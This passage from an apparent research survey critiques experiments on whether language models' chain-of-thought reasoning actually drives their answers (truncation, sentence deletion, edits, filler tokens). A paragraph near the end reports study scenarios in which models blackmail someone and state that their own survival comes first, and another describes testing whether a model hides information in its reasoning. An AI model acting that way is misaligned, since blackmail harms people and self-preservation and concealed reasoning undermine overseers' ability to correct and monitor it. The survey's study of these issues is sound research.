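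*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) reports a seemingly conflicting result: accuracy fell almost in a straight line as more text was missing from the end of the reasoning. But an average over many problems would look smooth even if each problem had a single sharp jump, as long as the jumps came at different places.

### Is the rest of the text inert?

Scalena and colleagues describe the sentences after the boundary as epiphenomenal. To test this, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025. They picked a fixed share of the numbers at random, shifted each by one to five, and had the model answer again. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers there. In the other, they kept the whole text and altered only numbers after the boundary. The table gives the share of runs in which the model still gave its original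 answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The gap is large, but the second condition also leaves the model a clean derivation, which was enough to produce the answer by itself, while the first leaves it only damaged reasoning. We would expect more answers to survive in the second condition even if the model gave every sentence equal weight. A fairer comparison would alter the early numbers and leave the later text clean, or show the model only the damaged later text.

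The second column also counts against calling the later text inert, because altering half the numbers in that text changed 28 per cent of the answers. Random sampling does not explain the changes, since the model always took its most probable token. One possible explanation is that the later text often restates the answer and the model copies the altered restatement. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examines this problem by leaving every step of a solution correct and replacing only the closing statement of the answer with a wrong one. Even if copying explains the 28 per cent, the later text still affects the answer, though perhaps only through a few sentences.

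Scalena and colleagues counted any different answer as a change, even if it wasn't the one the new numbers implied, so the experiment also does not show that the model followed the meaning of the altered text.

More generally, removing a check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, but this doesn't show that the check could not have changed it. Suppose a model works out that 17 times 24 is 408, then checks the total by writing that 408 divided by 24 is 17. Cutting off the check leaves the answer at 408. If the model had first written 418, the same check might have exposed the mistake.

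In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) found evidence that later reasoning sometimes changes a model's answer. Lorup forced an answer from Qwen3.5-9B every 2,048 tokens. Between 54 and 64 per cent of the model's reasoning came after the point from which every forced answer matched the final one. That point can be identified only in hindsight, so this percentage is weak evidence of whether the model could safely have stopped early. When Lorup stopped the model as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points on a set of hard problems and by 2.4 on a broader set. Some answers that looked settled were wrong, and the model would have corrected them if it had continued.

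Scalena and colleagues also selected which chains of thought to study. They dropped those where the model was already right without reasoning, and those where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This is reasonable because they wanted to locate a jump in confidence, which requires chains that contain one. But it removes the cases where the whole chain is most likely to be unnecessary, and those where reasoning led the model to a wrong answer. The percentages therefore apply to problems on which reasoning helped a great deal, not to the models' ordinary output. A further filter dropped cases where two different answers began with the same token, which affected 57 per cent of gemma-4-26B-A4B-it's 90 chains of thought on AIME 2025.

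Forcing a model to answer early can affect the result. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested three versions of the small model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on adding four-digit and six-digit numbers. Accuracy followed a U shape. The models could often give the right total before any reasoning, usually failed after the first few steps, and recovered near the end. A model interrupted halfway through a column of digits may simply be more likely to give an intermediate figure, and Dalton does not conclude that the models had lost the answer.

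In Dalton's experiment, at most 18.8 per cent of cases in any group had reached a correct answer by halfway through the reasoning and kept it at every later test. Dalton tested small models on simple sums, so the result does not overturn the earlier boundaries found for reasoning models. Still, the filter used by Scalena and colleagues would have removed every case that began with a right answer, and with those cases the left-hand side of the U. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the forcing phrase pushes a model to commit to an answer when it might have kept reasoning. They also caution that later text may have uses their test can't detect, such as supporting the next turn of a conversation.

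### Answers available before the model states them

The experiments described so far compare a model's forced answers with its final one. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) also compared the forced answers with what a reader could gather from the text. They tested DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires several steps of reasoning.

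At each point in the reasoning, they predicted the final answer in three ways: they forced the model to answer, used a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states), and asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far indicated an answer. They let Gemini decline to choose so that it would not simply solve the question itself.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before Gemini could identify the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started lower and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy changed over the course of the reasoning. A gap near zero between the two rates means that both accuracies rose at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012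 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS 120B, with average gaps of 0.435 and 0.227.

They call reasoning *performative* when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. In one example, about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90 per cent from the first step. DeepSeek-R1 nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

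Performative reasoning is unfaithful, but it may still affect the answer. Stopping the model early is one way to check. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95 per cent confident, it used 68 per cent fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97 per cent of its accuracy. Most of the omitted text therefore made little difference to the score.

In another of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. It started out favouring the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 per cent. At step 38 the model noted the difference between the two versions and changed its answer. Across all the MMLU-Redux questions they examined, such reconsiderations, realisations and reversals were about half as common per step when the probe was confident throughout. Early confidence thus usually lasts, but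 the model may still change its answer after a high reading.

Boppana and colleagues say the difficulty of the question matters most, while Scalena and colleagues say the model family does. Part of the disagreement may come from the selection described above, since dropping questions that a model can answer without reasoning removes many of the easy ones. Dalton adds that decoding an answer early does not show that the model has committed to it, because the hidden states may contain the information while the model's most likely reply is still something else.

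### Deleting single sentences

Truncation always removes the end of the reasoning, including any conclusion, whereas deleting individual sentences lets a researcher test one step at a time. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) did this with 16 models on up to six tasks, using only the models' text output. They define *necessity* as the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and *sufficiency* as the share that recover the answer when shown alone. In the selected results below, the film-review task is to say whether a review is positive or negative, and the mathematics task consists of school word problems.

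| Model | Task | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Film reviews | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Mathematics | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| o4-mini | Film reviews | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| o4-mini | Mathematics | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty sort the results into three modes, using cut-offs of 20 percentage points for the gain in accuracy from reasoning and 20 per cent for necessity. Reasoning is *genuine* if it improves accuracy and its individual steps matter, *scaffolding* if only the first is true, and *decorative* if neither is. Kimi-K2.5 is their clearest case of scaffolding. It solved 2 per cent of the mathematics problems without reasoning and 96 per cent with it, yet deleting a sentence almost never changed its answer. They conclude that the reasoning helps through its structure rather than its content.

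Their test does not support their conclusion, which would make Kimi-K2.5 a striking example of semantic epiphenomenalism. The test never replaces the content of the reasoning. After deleting a sentence, they show the model the question again with all the other sentences, including the model's conclusion. Suppose a model has written that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 68, and that 340 plus 68 is 408. If the first statement is deleted, the last one still contains both 340 and the total, so the model can still use the deleted result. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also reports null results from removing single steps, and attributes them to this kind of redundancy.

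A sentence may also have had its effect before the researcher deletes it. The model wrote that 340 plus 68 is 408 partly because it had written 340 earlier. If the researcher deletes the earlier line and keeps the later one, the main effect of the earlier line remains in the text. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, distinguish effects within one fixed text from effects on what the model would go on to write. To find the second kind, a researcher has to remove the step and let the model write the rest again. A step that strongly affects how the reasoning develops can have almost no effect on the final answer when the rest of the text is kept fixed.

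Their own method studies a fixed text, but it measures how each deletion changes the probability of every later sentence as well as the answer. It can therefore detect that the line containing 340 made the final sum more likely. A version that needs more computation also deletes pairs of sentences, which helps when two sentences repeat each other. However, it combines the results by adding up a separate contribution for each sentence, which cannot fully represent a case where only deleting both sentences makes a difference.

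The sufficiency figures have a simpler flaw. When Basu and Chakraborty tested a sentence "alone", the prompt still contained the film review, so GPT-5.4's 98.2 per cent may show only that it can tell a positive review from a negative one.

The figures for o4-mini are suspicious for the opposite reason. A review has only two possible verdicts, so guessing would recover the original one about half the time, and a rate of 1.6 per cent is hard to explain by lost reasoning. It would make sense if many replies were empty or unreadable to the scoring program, since these would count as changed answers. Basu and Chakraborty found a related scoring error in another task. When they corrected how their program extracted answers about news topics, Claude Opus's necessity fell from 73 to 3.5 per cent, so high necessity figures need as much scrutiny as low ones.

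### When another cause would have done the same

Some of these problems come from particular experimental designs, but any test that removes a possible cause and looks for a change can miss causes. Lawyers call this kind of test the but-for test, and Plantinga's rough and ready test has the same form. The philosopher David Lewis defined causal dependence this way in 1973, but held that one event can cause another even if the second does not depend on the first.

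Two kinds of case show why. One is overdetermination, as when both assassins fire at once. The other is *preemption*, in which only one cause operates, but a backup would have taken over if that cause had failed. Suppose the second assassin would shoot only if the first one missed. The first assassin's bullet kills the victim, but the victim would have died even without it.

Let $T = 1$ if the text leads a language model to its answer, and $L = 1$ if the latent route does. The model gives the answer if either is 1. The table shows what happens when a researcher deletes the text, which sets $T$ to 0.

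| Case | With the text | Text deleted | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ignores the text | $T=0,\ L=1$ | $T=0,\ L=1$ | No |
| Overdetermination | $T=1,\ L=1$ | $T=0,\ L=1$ | No |
| Preemption | $T=1,\ L=0$ | $T=0,\ L=1$ | No |
| No latent route | $T=1,\ L=0$ | $T=0,\ L=0$ | Yes |

Deleting the text gives the same result in the first three cases, although the text helps produce the answer in two of them. In the preemption case, the model reaches its answer only through the text. So when Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning rarely changed answers to easy science questions, the model may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have used that reasoning to reach answers it could have found without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, similarly argues that researchers who disable one internal part of a neural network at a time will systematically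 miss causes that have a duplicate elsewhere.

Basu and Chakraborty try to rule this explanation out, but their argument has two errors. They argue that if a model has $k$ independent routes to an answer, removing one step can disrupt at most one of them, so necessity is at most $1/k$. They infer that GPT-5.4, with a necessity of 0.1 per cent, would need at least 1,000 routes to judge a film review, which is absurd. But their bound implies that $k$ is at most 1,000, not at least 1,000. They also overlook that each route is sufficient on its own. With two such routes, blocking one never changes the answer, so necessity is zero. GPT-5.4 would therefore need only two routes, one directly from the review and one through its written reasoning.

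Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of causation offers a more refined test, which lets us hold other variables fixed while we change the suspected cause. In the preemption case, we would hold $L$ at 0, its actual value, and delete the text. The answer would then disappear, so the text counts as its cause. In the overdetermination case, the actual value of $L$ is 1, so we would have to switch the latent route off to get the same result. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) finds that the theory improves on the but-for test but does not always distinguish the two kinds of case correctly.

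A researcher who can only edit text cannot hold the latent route fixed, but can choose problems that the latent route cannot solve. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) studies what it calls maximally serial tasks, which a model cannot shortcut. It proves that replacing the reasoning with something that does not depend on its content lowers any transformer's accuracy to a ceiling fixed by the task, and that no training can prevent this. Removing the text gives a clear result on such tasks because the latent route cannot make up for the loss.

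On ordinary questions, the answer a model would give without reasoning often matches the one its reasoning supports. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied three models with seven or eight billion parameters. In their main case, Mistral-7B on commonsense questions, the more confident the model was before reasoning, the more likely its reasoning was to support the same answer. When the two answers match, deleting the reasoning doesn't show whether the model used it. A text that supports a different answer, like the one with 418 bottles, can avoid this problem.

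## Changing what the reasoning says

In a content edit, the researcher makes one statement in a chain of thought false, then either asks for the answer immediately or lets the model continue from the altered text. The researcher works out in advance which answer the altered text implies, such as 409 instead of 399 in the bottle example.

An answer of 409 is then evidence that the content of the reasoning caused the answer, while an answer of 172 shows only that the edit disrupted the model. Counting right and wrong answers does not distinguish these cases, and neither does counting every different answer as a change, as Scalena and colleagues did when they altered numbers.

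*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether an edit leads to wrong answers through its content or only by confusing the model. It alters one step of a correct solution, cuts off the rest and has the model continue. The model may reach the right answer without mentioning the error, correct the error openly, or carry it through to a wrong answer. On all three sets of problems, the model repeated more of the tokens introduced only by the edit when it carried the error through than when it silently reached the right answer. So the wrong answers came at least partly from the edit's content.

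### Edits that point to a particular answer

Direction is easiest to check when the model has few options. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b move through a small text grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each turn it wrote its reasoning and then chose left, right, up or down. The researchers paired the prompt from one turn with reasoning from another turn that had ended in a different move, and forced the model to answer.

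They made 396 such pairs, using the first 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the other turn's reasoning. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much reasoning was transplanted, to the move that matched that reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the prompt. If the transplant had merely confused the model, the model would not have favoured one particular move in this way.

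In a second experiment, Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was the correct move. The sentence always switched the forced answer when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and switched it in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6 per cent of the time, which roughly indicates how much disruption any added sentence causes.

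The added sentence states a conclusion without an argument, so this experiment shows only that the model accepts conclusions. The shortest transplants, at 10 per cent, are better evidence about reasoning. About a third of the partial texts elsewhere in the study ended before the model named any move as its decision, so many of these transplants probably contained no move to copy.

Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* covered more models and more kinds of edit. It tested eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model received 30 problems with four edits apiece (an arithmetic error, a reversed logical step, a swapped fact and a deleted step), for a total of 1,320 trials. In each trial, the model had to give two answers, one by following the altered reasoning and one by solving the problem from scratch.

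Saffarini counts reasoning as decorative if the model's answer stays the same after the edit even though the model can repeat the altered reasoning when asked. The repetition requirement excludes models that could not follow the altered text. By this definition, the reasoning was decorative in about a fifth of trials.

Saffarini reports 56.1 per cent faithfulness across all trials. The newest large models scored 67 to 69 per cent, older ones 50 to 59, and the smallest 35 to 42. The 56.1 per cent and the fifth leave roughly a quarter of trials unaccounted for. These presumably include trials in which a model could not follow the altered reasoning through. The newer models may also have scored higher partly because they are better at following instructions, since they produced one of the two answers on request. The pooled figures also mix content edits with deletions, and a deleted step, unlike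 a false one, need not imply a different answer.

*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* applies the content edit to agents, which are models that call on outside tools. It compares how likely the evidence is to support the final answer when the agent writes particular reasoning steps, when the reasoning is edited, and when there is none. The evidence is kept fixed, so an edit can't change the answer by sending the agent to look up something else. But a confused agent would also give unsupported answers, so a drop in support would not by itself show that the agent had followed the edited text.

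### Scoring each step

Editing one step may not reveal its influence on the answer if another step supports the same answer. If a model multiplies 17 by 24 and then checks the result by division, falsifying the check leaves the answer at 408 because the multiplication still supports it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) address this in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* by testing each step twice, once with the preceding text intact and once with small random amounts added to the numbers in that text.

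Let $a$ be the model's original answer, $c$ the text before a step $s$, and $c'$ and $s'$ the altered versions. The researchers cut the text off after the step, force an answer, and compute

$$N = P(a \mid q, c, s) - P(a \mid q, c, s')$$

$$S = P(a \mid q, c', s) - P(a \mid q, c', s')$$

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|N| + |S|\right)$$

They call $N$ necessity, $S$ sufficiency, and their average the True-Thinking Score. (Basu and Chakraborty used "necessity" and "sufficiency" for tests that delete sentences.) In an invented example, suppose the probability of 408 is 0.98 with the correct check and 0.97 with a false one. If the earlier text gives 418 instead, the probability of 408 is 0.62 with the correct check and 0.04 with a false one. Then $N$ is 0.01, which alone would make the check look useless, but $S$ is 0.58 and the score is 0.295.

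In their summary of the work, Zhao and colleagues describe two ways a step can matter. An "and" step determines the answer jointly with the steps before it, while an "or" step would be enough to determine the answer without them. The second test is meant to detect "or" steps.

A step counts as decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60 per cent of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. When a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 worked on AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03 and only 6.4 per cent of steps scored above 0.3. High-scoring and low-scoring steps were mixed within the same chain of thought. The scores also predicted which steps the model could do without. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of its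 steps, but lost accuracy quickly without the highest-scoring ones.

The score measures only how much the probability of the original answer changes, not whether it rises or falls. Zhao and colleagues discard the sign deliberately, because a mistaken step can influence the answer as much as a correct one. But like total variation distance, the score does not record where any lost probability went, so a high score shows that the step mattered but not that it mattered because of its content.

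The other problem is that early steps can score too low, because the model has to answer immediately after the step, before it has written anything that builds on it. If a model that has written only "17 times 20 is 340" can't yet give the final answer, 408, the probability of that answer is low whether the line contains 340 or 343. The line then scores near zero, although every later line may depend on it. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher, as we would expect if this happens often. Their percentages therefore probably overstate how much of the text is decorative.

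### Copying a stated answer

Most chains of thought state their answer before they end. If an edit changes that stated answer, the final answer may shift toward the edited one even if the model uses none of the argument.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*. Their model reads a car's camera images, writes its reasoning and issues a driving command. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's commands that are right with the share of the right commands it finds. The model scored 72.14 per cent with its own reasoning, but only 11.84 per cent when they replaced that reasoning with a fixed passage that concluded "turn right".

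Lin and colleagues then kept the model's own description of each scene and reversed only the direction words in the decision, to check whether the model was just copying the direction. The score fell to 16.80 per cent. They infer that the model follows the conclusion of the reasoning, not its surface wording.

The second experiment does not rule out copying, because the altered text still states the wrong move. In one example, the text cites a left-turn sign for the lift and then says that "the navigation decision is to turn right". A model would turn left if it reasoned from the sign and right if it copied the stated decision. The fall in the score fits copying at least as well as reasoning. A better test would change the sign in the description and leave out the decision.

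Still, the result shows that judging the influence of reasoning by its benefit can be misleading. The edits show that the reasoning largely controls the command, even though a version of the model trained without reasoning scored slightly better, at 73.49 per cent. If that control comes through content, this is a mild case of Plantinga's third possibility, in which content has an effect and the results would be better without it. The edits had a much smaller effect when the model had to plot a path. The average error rose from 1.83 metres to 2.00 with the fixed passage and to 1.88 with reversed directions.

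*The Last Word Often Wins* varies the reasoning and the stated answer independently to separate their effects. The models received school word problems with either correct or corrupted reasoning, followed by a closing line that gave either the right or a wrong answer. The table shows how often they answered correctly.

| Reasoning | Closing line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | 100% | 100% |
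| Corrupted | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The closing line clearly matters more. The paper's estimate that the reasoning makes a difference of only one to five percentage points comes from the first two rows, where the right answer is already there to copy. When the closing line is wrong, correct reasoning raises accuracy by 38 points for the smaller model and about 31 for the larger, so even these small models made some use of the steps.

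Larger models relied less on the closing line. When the steps were correct but the closing line was wrong, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time, Qwen3-14B 48 per cent of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B once in 100 problems. Qwen 2.5-32B could solve only 30 per cent of these problems from the question alone, so it must usually have taken its answer from the steps. It may still have copied the result of the last calculation, which is normally the answer in this kind of problem.

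The best control uses text that never states the answer. The same paper includes 60 synthetic problems in which the early steps assign values to named quantities and the last steps do not restate the result. Phi-3-mini solved 80 per cent of them with correct reasoning and 23.3 per cent with no reasoning. Corrupting the first third of the reasoning cut its accuracy to 3.3 per cent, while corrupting the last third left it at 70 per cent. If the model had ignored the false values, it should have done about as well as it did with no reasoning. Its much lower score suggests that it used them, although accuracy does not show whether it gave the answers those values implied.

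A model that copies a stated answer may be responding to content rather than form. If it accepts "The answer is 24" because of what the sentence means, it is responding to the content of that one sentence, whereas a model that outputs the last number it has read is not.

### Silent correction

Copying can make the argument seem more influential than it is. Error correction does the opposite, because it leaves the original answer in place.

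Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, studied this in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They altered a number in a correct solution to a word problem and had the model complete the text. They checked by hand that each error would change the answer if the model carried it through, so a right answer meant the model had not done so. They then read the completions to see whether the model had pointed out the error or reached the right answer without mentioning it.

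All three models recovered more often when the error was 101 than when it was 1. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, nearly all of this increase came from recoveries in which the model never mentioned the error. A model that ignored the text would recover equally often whatever the size of the error. The models must therefore have read the false number in at least some of the recoveries where they didn't mention it, so an unchanged answer can be a sign that content matters.

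Newer models can also reach the right answer despite an uncorrected error in their written reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results on *GSM8K-Error*, a set of school word problems with mistakes inserted into the reasoning. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the right answer without correcting the error in the text in 55 to 78 per cent of cases, and corrected it openly in less than 6 per cent. Qwen3-4B openly backtracked and recovered more often, in 42.7 per cent of cases, and in 81.9 per cent on a similar set of harder problems. The paper concludes that the R1 models corrected the error internally, rather than ignoring the reasoning and solving the problem again while writing the answer.

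One of Saffarini's results seems to count against the idea that the models kept their answers because they corrected the errors. When asked whether an altered chain of thought contained an error, the eleven models found it only 4.1 per cent of the time with a hint and 1.5 per cent without one. However, a model may compensate for an error in its hidden states without being able to report it. The format of the text also matters a great deal. When Saffarini used a template with numbered steps instead of the model's own paragraphs, apparent detection rose above 95 per cent, because the models could now succeed by spotting an odd piece of text.

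Researchers can make correction less likely by forcing an immediate answer, as Okcu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues did, but the model may still correct the error without writing the correction down. An error is also harder to correct if nothing else in the text contradicts it. Yee and colleagues found that GPT-4 recovered most often when the right number had appeared earlier in the text, and least often when the researchers repeated the false number later. *The Last Word Often Wins* recommends, as a control, giving the model the question alone and using problems it can't solve that way. This makes it unlikely that an unchanged answer came straight from the question, but the model may still recover the right value from other parts of the reasoning.

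### Text the model would not have written

Edited text may also have an unusual effect because it is unlike anything the model would write. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) examined this with four reasoning models in invented scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in another context. Others came from *resampling*, in which the model repeatedly writes the next sentence itself and the researchers pick one that expresses the intended idea.

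The first three kinds of sentence had almost no effect, while resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5 per cent of handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11.4 per cent of resampled ones. Small effects from handwritten edits are therefore weak evidence that a model's written reasoning doesn't affect its behaviour.

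However, the comparison does not isolate naturalness, because a sentence the model writes for the situation may also have more specific content than a general expression of doubt.

Models sometimes recognise inserted text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang and Mahajan (2026) edited models' earlier replies to go against the models' usual preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected the insertions in 9 to 35 per cent of cases, with no false alarms. Models often went back to their usual answer without saying that the inserted text was not their own. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether they flagged the insertion, while a mismatch with their preferences mainly affected whether they went back. Matching the model's style would thus make an edit harder to notice, but might not stop the model from returning to its usual answer.

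The style of a model's reasoning can affect its answer separately from the meaning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) describes seven kinds of intervention on the reasoning of nine models, using 600 problems that every model had solved. After each intervention, the model resumed its own chain of thought. Changes in style, as well as errors in meaning, made some models less likely to recover. If an edit changes both style and meaning, the change in style may therefore be what alters the answer.

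Several of the studies above reduced these problems by using text the model had written. Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from other turns by the same model, and Lin and colleagues took their fixed passage from the model's own output. *The Last Word Often Wins* compared solutions from the benchmark with solutions written by Qwen 2.5-3B itself. The model followed a wrong closing line in 63 per cent of cases with the benchmark solutions and 69 per cent with its own, so the origin of the text made little difference in that experiment.

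### From edited text to the model's own

If editing the reasoning shifts the answer in the direction the edit implies, and the controls hold, then the content of the text can influence the answer. This does not show that the model's own, unedited text did so on a given occasion, because a model can follow an inserted sentence without having needed the one it replaced. In an ordinary run, the text and the model's latent computation usually support the same answer, and either might have produced it, as in cases of preemption.

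Edits may also provoke behaviour that is rare in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a search for silent corrections in unedited reasoning. The only ones found were probably cases where the model had seen the question in training and already knew the answer. Silent correction may therefore be mainly a response to planted errors.

Resampling comes closer to testing the model's own text, because it compares what the model wrote with what it could just as easily have written. Macar and colleagues had models continue from many points in the blackmail scenario and looked at runs in which a given idea never came back. Statements of self-preservation, such as the claim that the model's survival comes first, usually disappeared after one to four resampling attempts. Losing them had almost no effect on the decision, so the stated motive seems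 to have had little influence. Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

In another experiment, they gave multiple-choice questions, each with a hint towards a wrong answer, to a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose 40 chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from each question and added growing portions of its chain of thought after it. The more of this text they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. With the hint removed, it could affect the answer only through the text the model had written earlier, so that text did have an effect. In the original runs, though, the hint was still in the prompt and could also have influenced the answer directly.

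## Separating the meaning from the words

When a researcher changes 408 to 418 in a chain of thought, the wording changes along with the meaning. The tests that bear most directly on semantic epiphenomenalism vary the two separately. Researchers replace the reasoning with meaningless text, reword it without changing what it says, or train a model on reasoning that has the right form but the wrong content.

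Even if the ordinary meaning of a model's written reasoning had no effect, the text could still help the model through its length alone or as a private code. Paraphrasing the text should hurt a model that uses a code, because the code depends on exact wording, but not a model that needs only the length. The two columns for semantic epiphenomenalism in the bottle example differed in a similar way.

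### Dots in place of reasoning

Filler tokens are tokens that contain no information about the question, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. Researchers put them between the question and the answer and check whether the model does better than when it answers immediately.

In 2023 Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found no gain over answering directly. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, pointed out that this might be a limit of the models of the time and not of transformers in general. They trained small transformers to write dots in place of reasoning, and the dots helped. But Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) note in *Reading Between the Dots* that the models learned to use the dots only when the training also included worked reasoning for the same task, broken into calculations that can run in parallel. This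 fits the limit on depth described earlier, since a model can't use dots to pass the result of one calculation on to the next.

Many newer models gain from filler without any such training. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers and on nested sums with five to seven operations. Each model saw ten solved examples, then answered without reasoning, either directly or after filler consisting of the numbers from 1 to 100. The table gives the accuracy of six of the models.

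| Model | Nested sums, direct | Nested sums, filler | Multiplication, direct | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

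Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, improving by 30 points on the nested sums. However, the researchers could not themselves insert filler into that model's replies, and they warn that selection effects may have influenced its results. GPT-5.5 scored at least 98.5 per cent on both tasks without filler, so it could gain at most 1.5 points on either.

There is good evidence that some models use the filler to work on the question. Brauer and colleagues found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36. Filler placed before the question gave no gain on any of their tasks, as expected, since hidden states at those positions cannot depend on a question that comes later.

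The researchers then translated the hidden states at the filler positions into their highest-ranked tokens and had a language model pick out the likely intermediate results. For a question that asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, these would be the two atomic numbers and their sum. Across four kinds of task, this method recovered the right values 82 to 94 per cent of the time. When the researchers copied the hidden states at the filler positions from one problem into another, the first problem's answer became much more likely, though the model being studied actually gave that answer in only 6 to 13 per cent of cases.

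So text can help a model even when its meaning contributes nothing, but extra computation does not explain every gain. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B. On multiplication, the kinds that did the most harm when the model had seen no solved examples helped the most when it had seen ten. Without solved examples, some of the gain on multiplication also remained when the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, so the model cannot have been working on the question at those positions. With Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals or fruits cut accuracy on multiplication almost to zero, because the model wrote at length instead of giving short answers. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) also reports gains from filler of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, mostly in smaller models. In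 one small model, periods worked best on general questions and line breaks worked best on science questions.

A row of dots has no content that could be idle, so it isn't a full example of semantic epiphenomenalism. Baherwani and colleagues found a closer one by accident. They trained Qwen3-235B to reason about two questions in turn, with a penalty if its reasoning about the first contained anything relevant to the second, to see whether it would hide useful information there. Instead, it wrote an empty passage for the first question and answered the second correctly 96.5 per cent of the time. Deleting the passage lowered accuracy to 94.4 per cent, and replacing it with a single random token restored the original accuracy. The model needed something in that position, whatever its content, though the effect was only about two points.

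### How much length explains

The gains from filler are small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems, as Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge. Models' ability to use extra length also doesn't show that ordinary reasoning is useful because of its length.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested whether longer reasoning makes a model more accurate. They had 25 models answer each question many times, then paired a short chain of thought with one from the same model that followed the same plan but was at least 50% longer. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the longer chains were 0.5 percentage points less accurate on average for 13 reasoning models that their developers had trained independently, but 1.9 points more accurate for a family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Where the longer chains did better, the extra text tended to contain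 checks of the result, while restatement alone made no difference.

The models wrote both texts, so the comparison avoids the problem of unnatural insertions. But two texts that follow the same plan can differ in content, since one may include a check that the other lacks. The comparison therefore does not hold content strictly fixed, though its result is still evidence against length as the explanation.

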